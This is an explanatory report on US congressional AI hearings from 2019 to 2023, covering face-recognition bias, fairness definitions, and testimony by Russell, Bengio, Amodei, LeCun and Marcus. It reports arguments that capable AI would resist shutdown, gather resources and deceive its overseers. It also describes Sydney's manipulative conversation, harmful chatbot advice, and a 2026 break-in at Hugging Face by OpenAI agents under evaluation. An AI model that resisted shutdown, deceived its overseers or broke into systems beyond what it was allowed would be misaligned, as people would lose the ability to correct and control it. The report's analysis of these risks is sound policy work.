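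Buolamwini, Garvie and Guliani went further and asked for a moratorium on police use. When Cummings asked Buolamwini how long hers should last, she said until scientific evidence showed that the technology had matured. Later in the hearing she also mentioned the lack of regulation. Good enough test results could satisfy her first condition, but they wouldn't weaken Ferguson's case for a ban on mass scanning.

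Cedric Alexander, a 40-year police veteran, disagreed with the moratorium. He accepted much of the criticism, and said that some departments couldn't explain the tools they had bought. But he thought face recognition was valuable against serious threats, and wanted training, published policies and common standards. Cummings answered that police were using a defective product. Their disagreement depended partly on how often the matches were right, which nobody knew because US police forces didn't have to report it. Without that figure, Alexander couldn't show that the benefits were large, and his critics couldn't say how many innocent people police had stopped.

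### Hiring, housing and public services

At the Science hearing on 26 June 2019, the same argument covered many more kinds of decision. The official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists Buolamwini with Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University; Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI; and Georgia Tourassi, who directed a health data institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

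Whittaker told members that AI was already helping to decide who got bail and who got hired, and that protections such as due process no longer covered it. Clark's testimony was closer to hers than a reader in 2026 might expect from OpenAI. He said that AI had become "good enough" to use widely, and that members should ask "good enough for who?" People who build these systems choose the training data and what counts as success, so their own values end up in the product.

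The witnesses' clearest example was an internal tool that Amazon built to rank job applicants and trained on ten years of its own hiring data. Buolamwini, citing press reports, said the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" or the names of certain women's colleges. It had learned this preference for men from the company's past hiring decisions, without being programmed to favour them.

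She raised the same worry about HireVue, a company whose software rated job candidates on video interviews, reportedly after learning from an employer's current top performers. If those performers were mostly men, the software might learn to look for men. She offered no measurement showing that HireVue's ratings were biased. She proposed outside testing and consequences for employers who broke civil rights law.

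Some harms don't show up in an error rate. Uber required drivers to photograph themselves so that software could confirm who was driving. One transgender driver reported having to pull over and lose working time for more than 100 of these checks in 18 months before the company suspended the account. Buolamwini called this an "exclusion overhead", the extra effort that people must make to fit a system designed around somebody else.

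In Brooklyn, 134 tenants of two rent-stabilised buildings opposed their landlord's plan to install a face-recognition entry system. More than 90 per cent of the residents were people of color, and many were women, children or elderly, all groups on which the technology tended to do worst. A false match might admit a stranger, but the software was more likely to fail to recognise tenants and lock them out. The Buolamwini statement to House Oversight used the case to show that a product's record in one place is weak evidence of how it will perform in another. The vendor had told tenants that 40 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used its system, but office staff at large corporations may look quite different from the residents of those buildings.

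Biased tools are a more serious problem in public services because people can't switch to another provider. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used a scoring tool to help staff screen reports of child neglect. Buolamwini drew on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argued that the tool flagged poor families too readily and overlooked serious neglect in richer ones.

Lenders and shops can discriminate through information that looks neutral, and Buolamwini gave the example of zip codes. In a practice called redlining, lenders and insurers once marked off minority neighbourhoods and refused loans there or charged more. Software that isn't given an applicant's race can learn the same pattern from addresses. Buolamwini cited a 2015 study that found a company charged more for its online test-preparation courses in areas with many Asian residents. US law already bans racial discrimination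 in lending, hiring and housing, but a person who suspects it has to prove it, which is harder when the company keeps its software secret.

Many of these cases are weaker evidence than the audits. Some are allegations in lawsuits, such as those of a Black Uber driver whose account the company closed and a Black teenager who said Apple had misidentified him as a thief. Others are press reports about tools that outsiders couldn't examine, which was part of the witnesses' complaint. Whittaker said that a few large companies controlled the industry and used secrecy law to make independent testing nearly impossible, and Buolamwini noted that auditors risked prosecution under a federal computer crime law. A lack of published measurements therefore doesn't show that the systems are fair.

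### Why "fair" needs a definition

If Congress required companies to test for bias, it would have to define a fair result. Hartzog (2023), the law professor on the September 2023 panel, thought this much harder than it sounds, and in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* quoted another scholar's remark that "the very choice of a mathematical definition of 'fairness' is a political one".

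In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 500 would. In both groups, the lender's software approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and would default | 40 | 100 |
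| Share of applicants approved | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

The lender can say the software is fair, because someone who would repay has the same 90 per cent chance of approval in either group. A civil rights lawyer can say it's unfair, because group B gets far fewer loans. An investor could object that approval is a weaker sign of repayment in group B, where nearly one in five approved borrowers defaults.

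A lender generally can't give two groups the same approval rate for applicants who would repay, the same approval rate for applicants who wouldn't, and the same repayment rate among those approved. If *p* is the share of a group who would repay, *r* the share of those applicants approved and *w* the share of the others approved, then the share of approved applicants who repay is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*). Even with the same *r* and *w* in both groups, that share changes with *p*. The difference disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate or the software never approves a bad risk. If group B has the lower repayment rate, tightening its approval rule until its loans are as safe as group A's would mean refusing more people in group B who would have repaid.

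Decades of refused loans can leave a neighbourhood with less wealth and a worse repayment record. Software that predicts repayment accurately would then perpetuate that disadvantage. A bias audit can't settle whether a lender should correct for it, because that is a moral and legal question.

Hartzog wanted lawmakers to choose the definition themselves. If they leave it to companies, he argued, each will pick one that suits it. In the example above, a law that only required companies to "test for bias" would let the lender pass by reporting equal error rates. He recommended treating unequal effects as a civil rights issue and enforcing existing privacy and consumer laws.

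### If the software becomes accurate

A case that depends on error rates gets weaker as companies reduce them, and IBM and Microsoft narrowed their gaps within about a year of the first audit. Garvie addressed this in May 2019, saying that face recognition was developing "incredibly fast", but that a better algorithm would not give reliable results if police kept putting in bad pictures. Her reply supports rules on police work even as the technology improves, but it doesn't justify keeping a highly accurate system from officers who use it properly.

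The witnesses had another answer that doesn't depend on errors. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, raised it in the same hearing when he said he was worried about systems that "work 100 percent of the time". Garvie pointed him to China, which she called a roadmap of what the technology could do without rules. Police with enough cameras and a database of everybody can upload a photograph and see where a person has been for the past two weeks, including at a rally, a rehab clinic or an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. Garvie said Chicago and Detroit had already bought the ability to scan faces in real time, though Chicago denied using it.

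Guliani told the House Oversight Committee that even perfect software would operate in a country where police stop and arrest people in poor and minority communities more often. Whittaker told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that even "100 percent accurate AI" could harm vulnerable people if someone used it to monitor and control them, and that technical adjustments alone wouldn't bring justice. Clark expected the technical faults to be easier to deal with than the question of who was using these systems and on whom.

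This second answer is stronger than the one about errors because no future test result can refute it, but it is harder to prove. Anyone with the photographs can check an audit's finding that a product fails on 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no similar test can show whether a city has become less free because its cameras recognise everyone. The answer must also address Alexander's objection, because an accurate system is the most likely to find a real attacker. People who accept every fact in Garvie's testimony could still disagree about how much police power is worth that benefit.

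### Hartzog's "half measures"

Hartzog built his Senate testimony on 12 September 2023 around this second answer. The other witnesses were William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. Smith welcomed regulation, including licences for advanced AI models and safety brakes on any AI that controlled critical infrastructure. Hartzog worried that lawmakers would adopt the rules that companies found easiest to accept and believe they had finished.

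He called such rules "half measures" and discussed four, all of which he considered necessary. One was transparency, but people may learn that a system has judged them and still be unable to do anything about it, and companies can disclose so much that the damaging part is hard to find. Another was ethical principles, which companies can write vaguely, ignore or assign to a board with no power. He pointed out that several companies had recently laid off their ethics staff. A third was giving individuals control over their own data and choices.

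His criticism of bias mitigation was the most surprising, since earlier witnesses had worked so hard to show that AI was biased. Hartzog agreed that it was, and thought the problem deserved attention, money and regulation. But he said that "accurate AI systems are, if anything, more dangerous", because less biased tools appeal more to powerful people, who can abuse them. A company that fixes its product's error rates may also avoid the question of whether anyone should build the product. *Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, makes the same point, that "even unbiased systems are a threat to the vulnerable".

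Instead of half measures, he asked Congress to make companies owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the people whose data they use. He also wanted companies to show a sound basis for using a technology before they deployed it, and lawmakers to ban the most dangerous uses.

Some proposals from Hartzog's allies fall short of this standard. Whittaker had asked Congress in 2019 for impact assessments, public disclosure, limits on trade secrecy and protection for whistleblowers, most of which would reveal a harmful system without stopping it. Buolamwini's call for opt-in consent resembles the individual control that Hartzog thought insufficient, although her proposed moratorium has much in common with his prohibitions. The transparency rules in the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had just published were a half measure by Hartzog's standard, but the framework went further by providing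 for lawsuits against AI companies that violated privacy or civil rights.

The record on voluntary measures mostly supports him. Buolamwini's group had invited companies to sign a pledge against abuse of face analysis, but she reported that very few vendors had signed and many prominent ones had declined. Whittaker said she knew of no company whose ethical promises were backed by public enforcement. Yet *Gender Shades* was a transparency measure with no legal force, and two of the world's largest technology companies changed their products after it appeared. Publicly naming a company sometimes works, at least for a fault that engineers can fix without giving up a product. But Amazon's reaction shows how strongly a company can resist.

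Hartzog and Dally disagreed most sharply about whether it was still possible to refuse AI. Dally told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", arguing that anyone could obtain the algorithms and no country or company controlled a chokepoint. Hartzog urged senators to resist the idea that AI systems are inevitable. Both can be right, since a government that can't stop people from copying software can still decide how its police may use it. San Francisco, for example, banned its own departments from using face recognition in May 2019, a week before the Oversight hearing.

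## The case for catastrophic risk: loss of control and extinction

Hartzog assumed that a government can still decide how its agencies and companies use AI. On 25 July 2023, seven weeks before he testified, the computer scientists Russell and Bengio told the same Senate subcommittee that people might lose that ability. They said that companies were trying to build systems more capable than any person, and that nobody knew how to give such systems safe goals. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified at the same hearing and warned about biological weapons. That May, all three had signed a one-sentence statement asking governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

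### Russell's argument

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, began by explaining that researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate or a destination, and the machine works out how to reach it. A more intelligent machine is better at this, whether or not it is conscious, and Russell thought films had misled people on that point. A human loses to a stronger chess program because the program plays better, regardless of whether it has feelings.

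Russell argues that the danger lies in the objective a machine is given. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. People always leave things out when they state an objective, because they take them for granted or never thought of them. If a weak machine takes an instruction too literally, its owner can switch it off and try again, but a machine more capable than its owner might anticipate this and prevent it.

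Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise sales and plans to switch it off at noon. The system predicts $60,000 of sales by noon, or $100,000 if it runs until evening. If only sales count, a plan that keeps the system running scores higher than one that lets staff switch it off, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. The same holds for most goals, because a machine can't pursue them when it is off. Extra money and computing power also help with most goals. Russell therefore expected more intelligent systems to prevent human interference, acquire resources and, if necessary, deceive people about their intentions.

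Such a system wouldn't need a robot body, because software could already send email, buy services such as DNA synthesis and hire people for physical tasks. Russell took his conclusion from the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Russell told the Senate Judiciary Committee that humanity had ignored this prediction, as if answering an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office reply.

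Russell's own research is on machines that aren't certain what their objective is. In what he calls an *assistance game*, the machine tries to help a person whose wishes it only partly knows. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth +2 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the machine proposes the action and lets her switch it off when the action is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or +6, so the machine does best by letting her decide. But this advantage disappears if the machine is sure it knows what she wants, and it shrinks if she makes mistakes. Russell told the senators that this technology was far from ready to be a required design.

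### Goals that nobody chose

Russell thought chatbots make the problem worse because their makers don't set the objective at all. Large language models learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell, win office or find a spouse. He thought a model might absorb these goals in the form of "modes" that a conversation could trigger. His example was "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages telling a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Nobody could look inside the model to find out whether it had a goal. Microsoft responded to the incident by limiting conversations to five prompts.

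The weakest step in the argument is the claim that models are forming objectives, and Russell worded it carefully, saying only that they "may" be. Sydney wrote like a lovesick person, but that doesn't show that it wanted anything. Russell also doubted whether ChatGPT used any coherent picture of the world to answer questions. His group had helped to show that Go programs rated far above the best human lost to an average player who used an unusual style. He took this as a reason not to trust such systems, but it also gives reason to doubt how soon one could outwit everyone.

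His real-world example of a badly chosen objective was social media. He told the senators that algorithms trained to maximise clicks had learned to manipulate users and polarise societies. He was more cautious when he set out the evidence in his written testimony, where he said that theory and simulations "suggest" this and that the companies' secrecy prevented large-scale tests. He had spent three years negotiating a research agreement with one platform before the company withdrew. His claim therefore remained a hypothesis, though researchers could perhaps test it if Congress gave them access.

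Neither professor said much about how a loss of control would lead to extinction. Russell mostly referred senators to books on the subject. He put more weight on the consequences of being wrong, and told them about Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in a speech in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how likely a particular catastrophe is.

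Russell didn't expect companies to slow down by themselves. He estimated that general-purpose AI could raise world output about tenfold, worth some $14 quadrillion in today's money, and compared that value to a magnet that would pull companies harder as they got closer.

### The rules Russell proposed

Russell admitted that nobody could write a rule that banned only the systems that threatened human existence. He proposed instead to ban particular behaviour by AI systems, such as breaking into other computers, copying themselves, helping terrorists build biological weapons or defaming real people. The government would take a system off the market if it did any of these things. Companies would also have to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and use that shutdown if the system began to replicate.

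Russell also wanted an absolute right for people to know whether they were dealing with a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. He proposed a new federal agency to license companies and register their systems. He thought this burden was modest because American restaurants need about ten permits to open, and food safety experts had told him that sandwiches are subject to far more rules than AI.

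The power to recall products would also change what companies spend money on. Russell had seen estimates that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing human-level AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. No agency could match that spending, but a company that couldn't sell a recalled product until it had shown that the fault wouldn't recur would have to pay for the necessary research itself.

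The rule was strict enough that it might have taken every chatbot off the market in 2023, when no developer could show that its chatbot would never defame anybody. Russell expected companies to complain that prevention was too hard, and told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this was "no excuse". A recall also works only while people can still withdraw the product, and Russell himself argued that one day they might not be able to.

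Russell suggested changing computer hardware to deal with that case and with criminals who ignore the rules. Computers now run any program unless they recognise it as malicious. He wanted them to run a program only if there is evidence that it is safe, perhaps a digital signature at first and later a mathematical proof that the chip could check. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could plausibly enforce this. But it would require replacing much of the world's computing equipment, and researchers would first have to work out what would count as a proof of safety for an AI system.

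### Bengio's timeline and the four conditions for harm

In the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told senators that he had once expected human-level AI to take anywhere from a few decades to a century, but now thought a few years to a couple of decades was plausible. The short end of that range worried him most, because he doubted that scientists, regulators and international bodies could prepare in five years. When Blumenthal said the panel agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", Bengio corrected him, saying that it could also take a couple of decades.

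He began his explanation of why such systems might be dangerous with the gap between ability and goals. He compared an AI system to a contractor. A contract can't cover every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose, and a more able contractor finds more loopholes. Designing a goal for an AI system is like drafting the contract, and the problem of making the goal have its intended effect is known as the *alignment problem*.

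A system's ability also doesn't guarantee good goals, because anyone who controls a capable system can replace a good goal with a bad one. Bengio's main scenarios were deliberate misuse, accidental harm from a faulty tool, and loss of control. In the loss-of-control scenario, much as in Russell's account, a system concludes that it must stay switched on to finish its task. Engineers usually close loopholes after they are exploited, but Bengio argued that with a superhuman system, each exploited loophole could do irreparable damage, so people might get only a few chances.

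He then listed four conditions that affect how much harm a system can do. Governments can act on each, so they could reduce the danger before anyone solves the alignment problem.

| Condition | What raises the danger | Measures Bengio proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Many people can use or alter the system | Licences; limits on releasing the most capable models |
| Alignment | The system's goals differ from what people intend | Independent audits; bans on powerful systems that aren't convincingly safe |
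| Intellectual power | Better algorithms, more computing power and more data | Registration of large training runs; records of the data used |
| Scope of action | The system can act through the internet, weapons or people | Limits on its internet access and tools |

He also suggested strict requirements, or even bans, for highly advanced systems built with methods that might give them goals of their own. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

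Bengio's case depends partly on where he puts the burden of proof. He asked senators to imagine a superhuman system with internet access and a bank account, and then asked whether it would be impossible for that system to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, pay people to do things for it or design a biological weapon. He said it would be hard to guarantee that it could not do these things, and that safety requires such a guarantee. The argument is difficult to answer if one grants him a superhuman system, but someone who doubts that such a system is near can accept it and still rank other problems higher.

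### Laboratories to defend against rogue AI

Bengio didn't think regulation would be enough. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that by his calculations the right rules could reduce the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He didn't show the calculation, and no senator asked for it. Some risk would remain, especially from people who ignore the rules, so he wanted governments to pay for research on defences.

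He proposed a network of secure laboratories in several countries, where AI researchers would work with specialists in national security and in biological and chemical weapons. Non-profit bodies would run them, because he wanted to keep the defense of humanity separate from making money. He preferred a network to one central institute because nobody knew which methods would work, so it made sense to try several. It also meant that if one participating government stopped being democratic, the others would still have the technology.

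When Blumenthal brought up the laboratories, Bengio suggested starting with the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) or the G7 group of rich democracies, according to the transcript by Hendrix. He said some of the research would stay classified, but basic safety rules needed to cover every country, and he named China as the first country to talk to.

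Bengio himself warned that the laboratories, which would use powerful AI to defend against powerful AI, could create the problem they were meant to solve. He asked for spending on safety at least equal to what the world spends on making AI more capable. That was a very large request, since Russell put investment in start-ups at $10 billion a month.

### Amodei on biological weapons

Amodei warned the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a risk that doesn't depend on the AI having its own goals. Anthropic had spent six months studying this risk with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making such a weapon require expertise that isn't in textbooks or on Google, which helps to keep the public safe. Amodei said that the AI tools of the time could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and that there was a substantial risk that systems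 could fill in all of them in two to three years. When Hawley asked for immediate priorities, Amodei said that Congress should aim to have controls in place by 2025 or 2026.

Amodei gave the committee his conclusion without the test results. Russell cited some published evidence, including an exercise in which MIT students questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. Nobody tried to make anything, and following the advice might be much harder than getting it. That is why Amodei's forecast was about the missing practical steps.

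### What the professors said about present harms

Russell and Bengio both raised present harms in their opening statements. Russell listed bias, disinformation, manipulation and effects on employment, and offered to discuss any of them, but said most of his work over the past decade had been on control. In a post on the day of the hearing, Bengio named discrimination and labour market disruption as existing harms before turning to severe risks.

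In his written testimony, Russell blamed bias on data that reflected past prejudice or left groups out, and on developers who misunderstood where people would use their systems. He wanted the government to define fairness precisely, possibly in different ways for different industries, and said that relying on companies' goodwill for compliance wasn't enough. Hartzog made much the same demand in September.

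Bengio treated bias as an example of misalignment, his main concern. In his terms, a face recognition system that works badly on Black people is misaligned because its designers didn't intend it to. He gave the example of a lending algorithm biased against people of colour, and said that this kind of harm "occurs frequently now".

This links the two warnings, but it covers only part of what the present-harms witnesses said. It fits Buolamwini's audits, where companies hadn't meant to build a product that failed on darker-skinned women, but not Garvie's concern about a city whose cameras track everyone accurately, because that system does exactly what its owner wants. Bengio's recommendations also show his emphasis. His testimony ends with a dozen more detailed measures, and none is specifically about discrimination, although his rules on documentation and audits could help expose it.

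The senators also shaped the discussion by asking about elections, deepfakes, privacy, musicians' incomes, chip factories in Taiwan and badly paid workers in Kenya. Nobody asked about lending or American policing. Russell came closest to either subject when he described a panel in China that gave awards to 50 leading AI start-ups. He thought state security was the main customer of about 40 of them, and that they were extremely good at recognising faces and even the way people walk.

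### LeCun's case for open models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton. According to Hendrix's transcript, he described AI as a basic technology, like the microprocessor and the internet, that people would use for good and bad ends.

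LeCun advised sharing AI openly. He argued that when companies publish their models, more people can find and repair weaknesses, and researchers and small businesses can use tools they couldn't afford to build. He thought AI would then progress faster, more reliably and more securely. He accepted that not every model could or should be open, and he welcomed standards for transparency and testing.

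LeCun didn't mention extinction or loss of control in his opening statement. That June, he had told journalists more bluntly that people who feared an AI takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. Russell's and Bengio's argument doesn't depend on that projection, because the system they describe has no wish to dominate anyone and resists being switched off only as a means to some other goal. LeCun could still reply that engineers needn't build systems that pursue a goal so single-mindedly, and the dispute would then be about whether companies know how to avoid building them.

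Bengio and LeCun disagreed less about timing than you would expect from their reputations. Bengio testified that LeCun also now thought human-level AI was plausible within a few years to a couple of decades, and that both of them believed current systems lacked parts of reasoning. If he described LeCun's views correctly, they mainly disagreed about what to do in the meantime.

The July panel had already responded to the case for open release. Amodei said that a company that controls its model can change it or cut off a user who abuses it, but can do neither once it releases the model. Bengio pointed out that training a large model cost about $100 million, but adapting a published one to a harmful task was very cheap. He had supported open software throughout his career, but he quoted Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Russell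 thought a company that published a dangerous model should perhaps be liable for the consequences, like one that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets.

LeCun's point about repairs is strongest for ordinary flaws. If researchers find that a published model helps people make weapons, its developer can fix the next version, but the copies already downloaded will still work. The July witnesses' position also has a drawback, because restricting release leaves the technology with a few large companies. Hawley called that outcome "the true nightmare". Bengio shared this worry and suggested that a substantial share of licensed organisations should have to serve the public. Amodei narrowed the disagreement by saying that the open models released so far posed fairly small risks and that he was worried about later, larger ones.

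### The 2023 forecasts three years later

Russell's list of what language models couldn't do is now largely out of date. He wrote that they couldn't deliberate at length before answering or reliably add large numbers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step, and in July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Russell also underestimated Chinese laboratories, which he said were mostly building copies of American systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model in January 2025.

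These misses suggest that he underestimated the pace of progress, but they don't weaken his main argument, because he had warned senators against complacency and said many groups were working on the gaps. His claim that more data and computing power alone probably wouldn't produce human-level AI is hard to test, since companies didn't rely on those alone.

Bengio's prediction about reasoning was more accurate. He had said that reasoning was the missing piece and that researchers could be close to a breakthrough, and o1 came out 14 months later. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, the method he had wanted governments to restrict in highly advanced systems until there was clear evidence of safety.

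Events have partly borne out Amodei's forecast. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. This was close to the date he gave, but "couldn't rule out" is weaker than finding that a system can fill in every missing step, and Anthropic was judging its own product. Nobody has publicly traced a large-scale biological attack to help from AI. That doesn't settle whether the capability exists, since few people try to make such weapons and safeguards may have stopped some of those who do.

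The closest match between the 2023 testimony and later events is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents three years later. Russell had named breaking into other computers as behaviour that should trigger a shutdown and a recall. In 2023 people had only just begun to turn chatbots into agents, and Amodei told the senators that the results were not very effective yet but might be "a taste of the future". The incident supports the claim that capable agents will do serious things nobody authorised. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Russell's argument, which concerns systems that people can't stop.

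Bengio's doubt that governments could prepare within five years also looks reasonable so far. In September 2026, more than three years after the hearing, senators were still negotiating over whether to make developers prove they had taken precautions. Meanwhile, academic warnings about catastrophe had reached Congress mostly outside formal hearings. Bengio reminded senators in the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for one of Schumer's closed forums that December, that the most advanced model of 2019 couldn't reliably count to ten. In later comments to a federal advisory committee on AI, he suggested offering poorer countries a share of AI's benefits if they accepted international monitoring. Hinton gave his September 2026 warning at a private briefing. Of the ten hearings in the earlier table, only the July 2023 hearing had computer science professors as witnesses.

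The largest claims are untested. Nobody has lost control of a superhuman system, and no government has built Bengio's network of laboratories or tried Russell's recall rule on a frontier model, so there is no evidence on whether either proposal would work. It is also too early to refute Bengio's timeline, because the five-year case that worried him most runs until July 2028 and his longer estimate until about 2043.

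## Gary Marcus at the May 2023 Senate hearing with OpenAI and IBM

On 16 May 2023, ten weeks before Russell and Bengio appeared, Gary Marcus testified to the same Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Marcus, the only academic of the three, was an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had also founded AI companies and was known for doubting the technology behind chatbots. ChatGPT was less than six months old. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a fake recording of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

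Gary Marcus was the only professor on the panel, testifying alongside executives from OpenAI and IBM. The session lasted nearly three hours, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record includes every exchange.

### A warning about unreliable machines

Marcus said the country faced a "perfect storm" of "corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, lack of adequate regulation, and inherent unreliability". Most of his examples concerned unreliability. A chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. Another seemed to have played a role in a suicide, and had asked the user why he hadn't killed himself earlier. A third, released to millions of children, advised a user posing as a 13-year-old on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

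Marcus expected the harms from AI to get worse. He said that foreign governments and other outsiders would use chatbots to spread lies during elections, and that insiders would use them to manipulate markets. As fakes became common, people could also dismiss genuine evidence as invented, and he said a lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to do so.

Marcus's evidence of corporate irresponsibility was mostly about OpenAI. Its founders had promised to work for humanity without needing to make money, but he said that seven years later it was largely beholden to Microsoft. He also described Microsoft's response to Sydney, its chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife. Marcus would have withdrawn Sydney temporarily, and when Microsoft didn't, he shifted his writing from mainly technical questions to policy.

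These incidents were real, but they don't show how often such things happen. Buolamwini could tell Congress what share of darker-skinned women a product misjudged, while Marcus had no comparable figure for false accusations or bad advice. To support his claim that chatbots change people's opinions, he cited a newspaper article and a study that he told the senators had not yet been peer reviewed.

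Marcus worried about companies releasing machines that worked badly to the public. Russell's worry in July was almost the reverse, that machines would pursue a badly chosen objective too well.

### Between the two groups

Marcus had signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Many signatories feared losing control of AI. When Hawley asked whether he still endorsed the pause, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted companies to delay releasing new systems to the public until they could show the systems were safe, but he didn't think research had to stop.

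That demand differs from the letter's, which was about training. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said nobody was going to pause, Marcus made a further concession. He agreed with Booker, and explained that he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem and to shift effort towards trustworthy AI. Altman opposed a pause of a set length, though he said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

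Marcus said little about extinction. He thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might be 50 years away. Late in the hearing he pointed out that the panel had hardly discussed long-term risk, but added, "I don't think that's where we are right now." He said a big advance in machines that improve themselves could come in two years or in 20. The shorter estimate now looks more realistic, since AP reported in December 2026 that the leading models were writing their own internal code.

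Marcus said little about civil rights. He listed bias among the problems companies hadn't fixed, but he mostly used the word for the way training data might slant a chatbot's answers. He didn't discuss policing, lending or hiring. He counts as a present-harms witness in that most of his examples had already happened, but his case had little in common with the one Buolamwini and Garvie made in 2019.

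Altman and Montgomery came closer to the familiar warnings about AI than Marcus did. Altman proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and suggested requiring licenses for models that could help create new biological agents. Montgomery wanted companies to test high-risk systems for bias and report the results. She told Hawley that AI "is not a shield", and that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible whether it used software or a person.

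### What each witness wanted

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses for two or three specific rules. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. He also wanted an agency that would monitor systems after release and could recall them, and public money for research on safer kinds of AI. Kennedy said he wasn't sure he agreed with the safety review.

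Over the whole hearing, the three witnesses described quite different systems of regulation.

| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under strict rules | What the model can do, or the computing power used to train it | How many people it reaches | What people use it for |
| Who enforces the rules | A new licensing agency | A new national agency, and eventually an international one | Mostly existing regulators, with more resources |
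| What companies must do | Pass tests for dangerous abilities and accept independent audits | Convince outside scientists that benefits outweigh harms | Disclose training data and assess the impact of high-risk uses |

In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to questions for the record, Marcus (2023) wrote that a small release for research might need only a simple registration. Before a large release, the company would have to submit a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough. Outside experts would examine it and could ask for more data or further safeguards. Auditors would keep checking the product after release for problems such as bias and medical misinformation.

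If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. A trial with 10 million would almost certainly reveal it, after about ten people had received the advice, while a release to 100 million would expose about 100. Marcus made roughly this argument at the hearing, saying that a smaller release would let a company "close the barn doors before the horses leave".

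This works best for faults that affect people one at a time and can be traced to the chatbot. It works less well for subtle manipulation because, as Marcus said, people may not notice it. A review tied to the size of the release would also miss harm that a system does before the public can use it. OpenAI's models were still under evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A licence for developing powerful models, which Altman seemed to favour, might have applied earlier. But Marcus did identify the right kind of software. He told the senators that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, an early program that let a chatbot use the internet and write code by itself, and that an outside agency should check such products for cybersecurity risks.

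In his written proposals, Marcus also wanted AI companies to train on copyrighted work only if its owners opted in. He suggested that after perhaps three years, companies whose systems couldn't identify and pay their sources should lose access to such work. Another written proposal would have the law hold companies responsible for indirect harm, such as when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots. He said he saw no immediate way to guarantee teenagers' safety with chatbots, and that restricting access by age was worth considering.

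### The argument about an agency

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, asked Marcus which existing agency could deal with AI. Marcus said several could help, but the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level agency because the risks were numerous and the technology changed quickly. He also wanted an international agency.

Altman then said he wanted to "echo support" for Marcus's international idea. Marcus wrote in a June 2023 post, *Two models of AI oversight*, that Altman had told him before the hearing that he liked the idea. Marcus had replied that Altman should tell the Senate, but never expected him to do it.

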